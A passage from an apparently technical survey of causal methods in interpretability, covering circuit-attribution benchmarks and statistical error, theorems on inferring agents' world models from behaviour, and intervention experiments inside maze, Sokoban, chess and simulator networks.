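| EAP | neither steps nor connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | steps × layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
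| Learned mask | length of training | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rank the input version of EAP-IG first across all tasks and models, with EAP and the activation version of EAP-IG close behind. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) used the input version to find the connections behind exaggerated statements of confidence.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small, given that the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was slow, and that the effects of patching connections one at a time don't predict the effect of patching many together. Too few examples would explain a score near 0.5 on the known circuit, but the score was 0.28, meaning that connections in the circuit tended to rank below the others, which points to a systematic cause. The benchmark tests whether a ranking yields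 good circuits, so a method can score best without measuring any single effect accurately.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the same benchmark from three teams that worked on circuits. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. This lowered the distance for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice to 0.04, slightly better than the best single method, but the team submitted results for only three combinations of model and task.

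### The sample of prompts

In a deterministic network, the uncertainty in an ACE comes only from which prompts the experimenter drew. If the individual effects have standard deviation s, their mean over n independent prompts has standard error s/√n, so halving the error requires four times as many prompts.

Prompts built from the same template are not fully independent. For example, Vig and colleagues built their 2,873 gender-bias prompts from 17 templates. If a component's effect depended only on the template, the standard error of its average effect would be s/√17, which is 13 times as large as s/√2,873.

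Another team in the shared task found that the EAP-IG scores of some connections were positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. They drew repeated samples from the training prompts (bootstrapping) and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. Together with changes to how they selected the remaining connections, this gave some of the best scores in the shared task. For Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, however, the distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few for the filter to work well, though Arad and colleagues do not test this explanation.

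*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the study by Méloux and colleagues that found such different circuits in a Llama model, also treats circuit-finding with EAP-IG as statistical estimation. Reporting how often each connection reappears in resampled data would reveal this instability, which a single circuit diagram doesn't show.

Reporting only the largest of many measured effects adds a bias. If 10,000 units have an ACE of zero, and their effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1, then the standard error with 100 prompts is 0.1. About 500 of the units will have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. If the units' errors are independent, the largest measured effect will be around 0.4, all of it sampling error.

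Measuring the chosen units again on new prompts removes this bias, and Bau and colleagues did something similar with their image filters. The Bonferroni correction is an alternative that needs no second sample. To keep the chance of any false interval among K components below 5%, it allows each one a chance of 5%/K. This is cheaper than it sounds. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of ±ε with probability 1 − δ if

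n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05 and a margin of ±0.05, estimating one component's average effect takes 738 prompts. Correcting for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small raises this to 1,732, and correcting for a million units raises it to 3,501.

None of this corrects the error in a gradient estimate. With a million tosses of a fair coin, attribution patching would still estimate the effect of zeroing h1 as very close to −0.5, with a very narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value of 0.

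### Intervals that allow stopping early

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of prompts in advance. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results seem clear, which makes false conclusions more likely. Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, which give an updated interval after each prompt. With probability 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true mean, so the experimenter can stop at any time.

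The guarantee covers one quantity chosen in advance, such as a circuit's mean recovery score over a declared distribution of prompts. It requires scores between 0 and 1 and prompts drawn independently from that distribution. Experimenters can sample interventions that seem likely to reveal failures more often, provided they choose how to sample each one before seeing its score and reweight the results to match the declared distribution. If they compare many components, they still need a correction such as Bonferroni's.

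Asiaee uses two kinds of confidence sequence. The simpler kind extends Hoeffding's inequality and gives wide intervals because it allows for the most variable scores possible. After 2,000 prompts, its margin is about ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for a Hoeffding interval with a fixed number of prompts. The other kind is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each candidate value of the mean. The method rejects a candidate if the gambler multiplies the starting money by 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the candidate is the true mean. When the scores vary little, the method rejects wrong candidates quickly and the interval becomes narrow.

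The table shows how many prompts Asiaee needed to certify the recovery score of IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small with 95% confidence.

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | At least 0.90, Hoeffding | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

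The number of prompts needed depends mainly on how far the true score lies above the threshold. The circuit with 7 heads recovers only slightly more than 0.95, so certifying that level took over four times as many prompts as for the circuit with 13 heads. Running a few hundred prompts is practical for one circuit, but doing so for every unit in a large model would again take too much compute. Researchers can first use gradients to select a smaller set of units, then measure those with exact patching and a confidence sequence.

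Sampling more often where failures seemed likely didn't speed up certification. For one pruned MNIST network, certifying 90% agreement with the original network took 131 samples with this method and 64 without it. Asiaee found the method more useful for discovering failures than for confirming that a network has few of them.

### Learning to predict interventions

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes saving runs by learning from exact interventions instead of using gradients. A network disturbs its own components, records the results, and trains a predictor on them. In a small artificial network, the predictor had to forecast the effects of untried interventions. As the number of component pairs used for training rose from 4 to 56, its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose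 from 0.629 to 0.883.

The predictor detected redundant components well, which gradients at the natural activations can miss. It did not reliably detect components that work only in combination, and using it to choose changes to the network was not significantly better than using the recorded results directly.

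## What an agent's behaviour shows about its learned causal model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that acts in an environment, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state and plans with its predictions, while a model-free agent learns how to act without building such a predictor.

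A model-free agent may still learn something about how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. If he was right, an agent could become very capable without a world model, meaning internal information from which we could predict the consequences of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the concept "loosely defined" and notes that it covers everything from predictors of the next state to models that generate observations and actions together.

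### An agent trained on causal puzzles

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained a model-free agent, an LSTM, on puzzles that each had a different causal graph. Each graph had five variables, one of them hidden, and each possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1. The agent had four steps to collect data. In the fifth, the environment forced one visible variable to −5, and the agent saw which one it was. The agent then picked a visible variable and received its value as a reward. The average reward is −1.25 for picking at random and 0 for only avoiding the forced variable. After training, the researchers fixed the agent's weights and tested it on 408 new graphs.

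Suppose A causes B with a weight of 1, and the environment forces B to −5. This doesn't affect A, which stays near 0. But in undisturbed data, such a low B would suggest that A is around −2.5, so an agent that relied on correlations would avoid A needlessly.

In one experiment, the agent collected only observations, although it could request samples in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5. It earned more reward than the best possible strategy based on correlations (p = 0.00006). The advantage appeared only when the forced variable had a cause in the graph, which is when seeing a value and setting it imply different things.

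Another agent could set variables itself while collecting data. Its overall advantage over the observing agent was uncertain (p = 0.06), but it did clearly better when a hidden variable affected both the forced variable and another one (p = 0.00001). A third agent had to work out what would have happened in the previous step under a different intervention, with the same random noise. It did better than the second agent only when several variables tied for the highest average value and the noise determined which was highest.

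These patterns are good evidence that the agents' choices depend on causes as well as correlations. They don't show that the agents learned this difference from passive observation, because every training episode ended with a forced variable and a reward that depended on the result.

### Experiments on the environment

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) treated trained agents as black boxes and intervened on their environments. In one test, an agent walks to a fork in a maze and turns left or right to collect a pill. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill position.

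| Probability of the correct turn | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, as in agent A's training | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, as in agent A's training | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Researchers set the pill to the left, whatever the floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Researchers set the pill to the right, whatever the floor | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Moving the pill from right to left raises the probability that agent B turns left from 0.004 to 0.996, an average causal effect (ACE) of 0.992. The same move raises agent A's probability of turning left only from 0.527 to 0.536, an ACE of 0.009, although the observed difference between the two pill positions is 0.983. Agent A's turn depends mainly on the floor and very little on the pill.

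Déletang and colleagues also tested whether agents remembered a cue from the start of a maze. One agent had internal memory and the other had none, yet both almost always reached the correct end. They then pushed each agent towards the opposite wall halfway through. The agent with memory still succeeded with a probability of 0.996, but the agent without memory fell to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other, because it had been using its position in the corridor as a record of the cue.

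A third test varied where rewards appeared in a room. An agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter collected 98.6% of the rewards placed there, but 71.1% of those placed in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

Each test shows what an agent responds to if the researcher thinks to change the right thing. We can study mathematically how much we could learn about an agent's world model from unlimited data on its behaviour. The answer depends on how many environments or goals the data covers.

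### Behaviour in one environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome according to an internal SCM. They also assume that this SCM correctly predicts the effect of every action in the environment where we have watched the agent. Even then, we may be unable to predict what the agent will do after an intervention.

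In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Each patient's blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1, and the AI is about to treat new patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two possible world models give the same probability for every combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, but they make different predictions for the new patients.

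| Probability of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, blood pressure left alone | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First model, blood pressure forced to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model, blood pressure forced to 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. We can't tell from the original data which model the AI has. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

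Sometimes the data does rule out an action. In this simple setting, we can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 if

P(Z = 1, Y = 1 under treatment 1) + P(Z = 1, Y = 0 under treatment 0) > 1,

where Z is blood pressure and Y = 1 is a good outcome. In the example the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, neither term can exceed the share of patients with Z = 1, so the forced value must already be present in more than half of them. Suppose the share is 90%, treatment 1 always works for these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The sum is then 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and we can rule out treatment 0.

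Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of actions it might take in a new one. But if we know that some mechanism in the new environment will differ and don't know how, we can't rule out any action, however much data we have from the old environment.

### Behaviour in many environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that we can watch in a very large set of altered environments. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible policy's. If regret is at most δ in all these environments, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects the reward, including those the agent never observes. The model is exact when δ is 0, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may go undetected.

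The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions:

- The agent's action doesn't change the variables that determine its reward. A forecast of the weather qualifies, but moving a piece on a chessboard doesn't.
- The best action depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could do the same thing everywhere.
- We have the agent's policy for every local intervention and every random mixture of them, and the agent knows which one applies. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant.

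The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides whether to take an umbrella, and gets a reward of 1 for taking it on a rainy day or leaving it on a dry one. The natural probability of rain is p. We tell the agent that we will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the overall probability of rain is q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when this reaches 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2.

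An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could switch at any q between 0.3125 and 0.4375. If we treated its switching point as optimal, our estimate of p would be between 0.11 and 0.27.

We can infer the causal arrows in an agent's model from its behaviour in a similar way. If setting the barometer reading never changes the umbrella decision but setting the air pressure does, the agent's policies fit a model in which pressure affects rain and the barometer reading does not.

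Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They recovered causal graphs and probabilities from the policies and compared the average errors at different levels of regret. The simulation demonstrates the method in very small environments that meet its conditions, but does not test whether any large trained agent meets them.

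The conditions are demanding enough to make the theorem seem circular. If an agent responds almost perfectly to every intervention we can describe, we should expect its responses to contain a causal model. Richens and other colleagues later wrote that assuming good performance under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model".

I would not call the theorem empty for that reason, since it rules out shortcuts.

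An agent that has only seen how often two variables occur together usually can't tell which one causes the other, so no training method can make it robust to interventions on both unless it gets more data or the environment meets extra assumptions.

### Behaviour across many goals

Most reinforcement-learning agents change their environment, so the umbrella theorem doesn't cover them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. Here a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

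The environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

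For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if δ = 0 and at most 0.10 if δ = 0.5. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) also has an error of at most 0.07 if it does so for goals with 1,001 subgoals. The bound is less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, it is 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition.

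The estimate comes from goals that the agent can meet in one of two ways. The agent must return to state s and take action a there a fixed number of times. Its first action commits it to either reaching s′ at most r times or reaching it more than r times. The table shows the chances of success for 20 attempts and P = 0.3.

| r | At most r times | More than r times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
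| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | more than r |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | at most r |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | at most r |

An optimal agent switches at r = 6, and 6/20 gives the correct probability of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at r = 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

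The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If an agent has to reach a goal state with its very next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. The best choice is the same whether two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 or of 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's optimal policy puts no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

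The world model also contains less causal information than the one Richens and Everitt recover. It covers the effects of actions, but not necessarily the causal links between variables within a state. An agent could predict how each action changes both the temperature and a thermometer reading without representing which one affects the other. It could then pursue any goal in its usual environment but fail after someone tampered with the thermometer.

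To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment.

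### Random policies and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires δ to be below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two options of an either-or goal always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices contain no information about P. With 100 attempts and P = 0.5, the new bound on the error is about 0.07 for δ = 0 and 0.12 for δ = 0.4.

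Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random. The agent chooses between reaching s′ on several attempts in a row and missing it on several attempts in a row. Suppose an optimal agent chooses one hit over four misses, but three misses over one hit. Then P is at least (1 − P)⁴ and at most (1 − P)³, so two questions place it between 0.276 and 0.318.

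Strangely, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no deadline, so an agent can achieve them by moving at random after its first action. It needs P only to decide which option to commit to. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might make the theorem false.

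These caveats also expose a weakness in the original theorem. Its proof works only if the agent does well on either-or goals that are close to direct tests of its knowledge of P. An agent could be excellent at ordinary long tasks, such as fetching objects or finishing a game, and still have no sensible policy for "take this action 100 times and get this result at most 37 times". The proof needs only a small set of these goals, but people don't usually give agents such goals.

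### What the policy leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true if an agent counts as having a world model whenever one can be calculated from its policy. The conclusion doesn't rule out producing a general agent through model-free training, or show that the trained agent predicts future states when it acts. They say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

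Two agents with the same policy can reach their choices in different ways. In the example with 20 attempts, one agent could follow a stored list with 21 entries: "more than r" for r from 0 to 5, and "at most r" for r from 6 to 20. We can infer from the list that P is about 0.3, but no entry contains that number and the agent never calculates with it. Another agent could store 0.3, calculate both options' chances of success each time and choose the option with the higher chance.

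No behavioural test can distinguish these agents, but intervening on units inside them can. Changing one entry in the first agent's list changes one answer, whereas changing the second agent's stored number from 0.3 to 0.6 moves its switch from 6 to 12 and so changes six answers together.

A list becomes impractical as goals get longer, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast. A network of limited size that handles very many goals probably reuses some calculation across them, and a stored transition model is an obvious candidate. This efficiency argument is plausible, but it isn't part of either proof, and we can't tell from it which units to look at.

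An agent may also have a world model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. It might predict its environment accurately but plan badly, and so fail too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that methods which read the agent's activations may find the world model in such cases. Their method doesn't need activations, so it can be used on an agent whose developer keeps the weights private.

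## Intervening on units inside reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have found representations of goals and planned moves inside trained agents and changed them to see whether the agents' actions change too. Most of these agents are model-free, and changing their activations can help show whether an agent calculates the consequences of its actions or uses stored answers.

### Three claims about an internal variable

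Suppose an agent pushes boxes around a grid, and some of its activations seem to represent the direction in which it will push a certain box. A researcher could make any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

- We can decode the variable. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicts the direction of the push.
- Changing the variable changes the action. If we overwrite "right" with "up", the agent pushes the box up.
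- The agent uses the variable as a model of consequences. It works out where each push would leave the box and chooses a push on that basis.

Decoding is weak evidence because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. In the coin network, a probe could read the output perfectly from h3, but changing h3 has no effect. An intervention that changes the action isn't enough for the strongest claim either. Some activations just before the output only encode the chosen action, so overwriting them will change what the agent does even though they encode no prediction. To support the strongest claim, we need to change what the agent predicts will follow from an action and find that its choices change to suit the new prediction. Similarly, Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model excludes representations of only the current state.

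### Effects over a trajectory

An image classifier gives one output and stops, but an agent's action changes what it observes next. For a recurrent agent with hidden state h, observation o and action a,

h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t), a_t = π(h_t),

and the next observation o_(t+1) depends on a_t. An edit to h_t can therefore affect later actions through the agent's memory, h_(t+1), or through the environment, o_(t+1).

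Consider an agent in a corridor with a visible target to its right. It updates its memory m by the rule m_t = 0.5·m_(t−1) + 0.5·c_t, where c_t is 1 if the target is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The agent steps right when m is positive and left when m is negative. Normally m stays at 1. If we set m to −2 for one step, the agent goes left. On the next step m is −0.5, so the agent goes left again. Then m rises to 0.25 and the agent turns round, because the new observations have overwritten the edit. It reaches the target four steps late.

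This edit has the largest possible effect on the first action but no effect on whether the agent reaches the target. If there were a pit one step to the left, though, the same edit would end the episode, even though the memory would have recovered two steps later. A report of an average causal effect for an agent therefore needs to state the time of intervention, the outcome and the horizon. It also needs to state whether the experimenter made the edit once or repeated it at every step, because repetition prevents the agent from overwriting it.

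### A goal in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

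The researchers looked for activations that track the cheese by inspecting one layer about halfway through the network. They found that 11 of its 128 channels, each the grid of outputs from one filter, were most active near the cheese. They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure is a good control because it measures how often the replacement changes the action even when the cheese location stays the same.

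Mini and colleagues also set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, and the agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are probabilities per step, so at 0.647 the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

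The experiments support the claim that changing the variable changes the agent's action. They don't show that the agent models the consequences of its actions, because the channels represent where the goal is, not what would happen if the agent moved.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban well in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network called a DRC, with three layers that each run three times before every move. Its hidden state has 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board.

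Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each had five possible values, including "never". A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than a probe given the same square of the raw board. The predictions for the whole board often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

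To test whether these variables affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for a suitable direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors |
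|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control succeeded in about 30% of levels in most conditions, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success rate also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. The probe vectors' advantage over them is clear in the third layer but modest for boxes in the first. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

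The experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a single edit would last, because the researchers repeated the short-route edit at every step and the long-route edit until the agent had followed that route.

Bush and colleagues argue that the agent plans, meaning that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The interventions are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the decoded route first ran into an obstacle and then changed. They also made the agent stand still for five steps before acting and found that the probes' predictions improved during the wait. They interpret this as the plan getting better, but the score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later did, not how good the plan was.

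Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the calculation more directly in another DRC agent. They found the plan without probes, by inspecting all 96 channels of the agent's hidden state, and classed 59 as path channels. Typically, each path channel is active on the squares where a box, or the agent, will move in a particular direction. Some store moves for much later, which lets the agent keep a plan for a second box that has to cross the same square after the first.

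The researchers first erased the channels' memory by setting each channel's previous value to zero and recomputing its activation from the latest observation. The channel could still respond to the board but couldn't carry a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also did this to random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

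They then tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the channels, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for box movements | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for agent movements | 20.7% |

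The channels with the highest scores reveal the least about planning, because they only pass the chosen action to the output. The channels for agent movements scored lower partly because they have an effect only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", since a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. That criticism fits the probes for agent movements but is too strong for box movements, where the probe directions did almost as well as the channels.

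The best evidence that the network models the consequences of its actions comes from its weights. The hidden state feeds back into itself through kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. In the channels for moving right, a kernel copies activation from each square to the one on its right, which is where a box pushed right would land. Other kernels extend a route backwards from a target or make it turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it. Two competing routes suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

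Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they zeroed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes then stayed active. They also multiplied the route-extending kernels by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

These kernels encode the change in position that each move causes, so they are part of a transition model in an agent that was not trained to predict the next state. They also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. However, the model is partial and doesn't seem to include Sokoban's reward penalty for each step, since the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent tends to prefer short routes only because the kernels finish building them sooner. A more direct test of the strongest claim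 would be to alter a kernel so that it predicted the wrong square for a push, then check whether the agent chose moves that made sense only if that prediction were true.

### Future moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives a probability for every legal move.

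The developers trained this network by supervised learning to reproduce the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, rather than having it learn by playing games itself. Those searches look ahead explicitly, so training pushed the network to reach the same conclusions in a single pass. Learned look-ahead is therefore less surprising here than in the Sokoban agents.

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. They count each side's move separately, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. For activation patching, they chose a single change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They measured how much the log odds of the correct first move fell.

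| Intervention | Fall in log odds | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move lands (layer 10) | 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most affected of 61 other squares |
| Zero one attention weight, from the third move's square to the first move's square | more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | much smaller effect from zeroing the same head's other 4,095 weights together |
| Stop heads that follow the third move's piece from reading its new square | at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | little effect for heads that follow other pieces, or for a random square |

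If a move had a probability of 50%, a fall of 1.88 would lower it to 13%, and a fall of 0.55 would lower it to 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

The last intervention in the table most directly tests whether a later move's consequences affect the network's choice. Some attention heads connect squares that a rook could move between, and others do the same for knights or bishops. If the third move takes a rook to h4, these heads can carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked that information but left the connection between the rook's old and new squares intact. The network could still represent the move, but lost much of its preference for the first move that prepares it. This is good evidence that the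 third move's consequences affect the choice of the first.

The results apply to hard puzzles that the network solves, and they were stronger when the first move sacrificed a piece. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position.

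Look-ahead can also have a large effect on the log odds without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) zeroed the outputs of all layers after each depth to see which move the same network would choose at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, the move at some intermediate layer was right but the full network chose another. The set of solved puzzles selected by similar criteria had 23,601. Patching, attention ablation and probing gave similar results on the failed and solved puzzles, so look-ahead was still working in the failed ones.

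The last layers seem to shift the network from the right move towards safer play. In 87.3% of the failed puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. An experimenter who measured only log odds would correctly find that the predicted moves have a causal effect, but could wrongly conclude that the network acts on them.

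### Editing a learned simulator

Some agents have an explicit world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next. These networks are designed to model consequences, so the main question is whether we can change one thing in their latent state (the hidden activations that summarise the scene) and have that change carry through to later predictions.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this in a very small setting with no agent. Their recurrent network has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide. They wanted to change one disc's velocity by editing the hidden state once, then let the network run for 12 steps without new observations or further edits.

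To find the right edit, Liu and Chen showed the network 1,024 pairs of scenes that differed only in one velocity component and recorded the difference in hidden state for each pair. They kept the few directions that accounted for most of these differences, then fitted a linear formula that uses the current scene and the desired velocity change to calculate how far to move the hidden state along each direction. Edits using four directions passed their tests, but edits using one or two failed, and they didn't try three. The scene also has four velocity components, two for each disc, but Liu and Chen do not claim that each direction corresponds to one of them.

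They then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks. The table shows the share of edits that met all the criteria for the following trajectory.

| Network | Scenes without contact | Scenes where the discs would have touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network fell short of the required share in scenes without contact, so the result just met the researchers' rule of two successes out of three. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks. The formula also worked for changing both velocity components of one disc at once, although the researchers had fitted it only to single changes.

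When Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position, the edited network passed the basic accuracy test in every case. The network also passed in controls with a random edit or no edit, so the test couldn't show whether the intended edit had worked.

### Where an edit goes

An edit to the four directions spreads into the rest of the network's calculation. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the edit through later steps. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of it, measured by squared size, still lay in the original four directions. A researcher who looked only at those directions would conclude that the network had overwritten the edit.

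In fact, most of the edit had moved to other directions. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and each step turns (a, b) into (−b, a). If we add 1 to the first number, then after one step the edited and unedited states differ by 0 in the first number and 1 in the second, so none of the edit remains in its original direction, but its size is unchanged.

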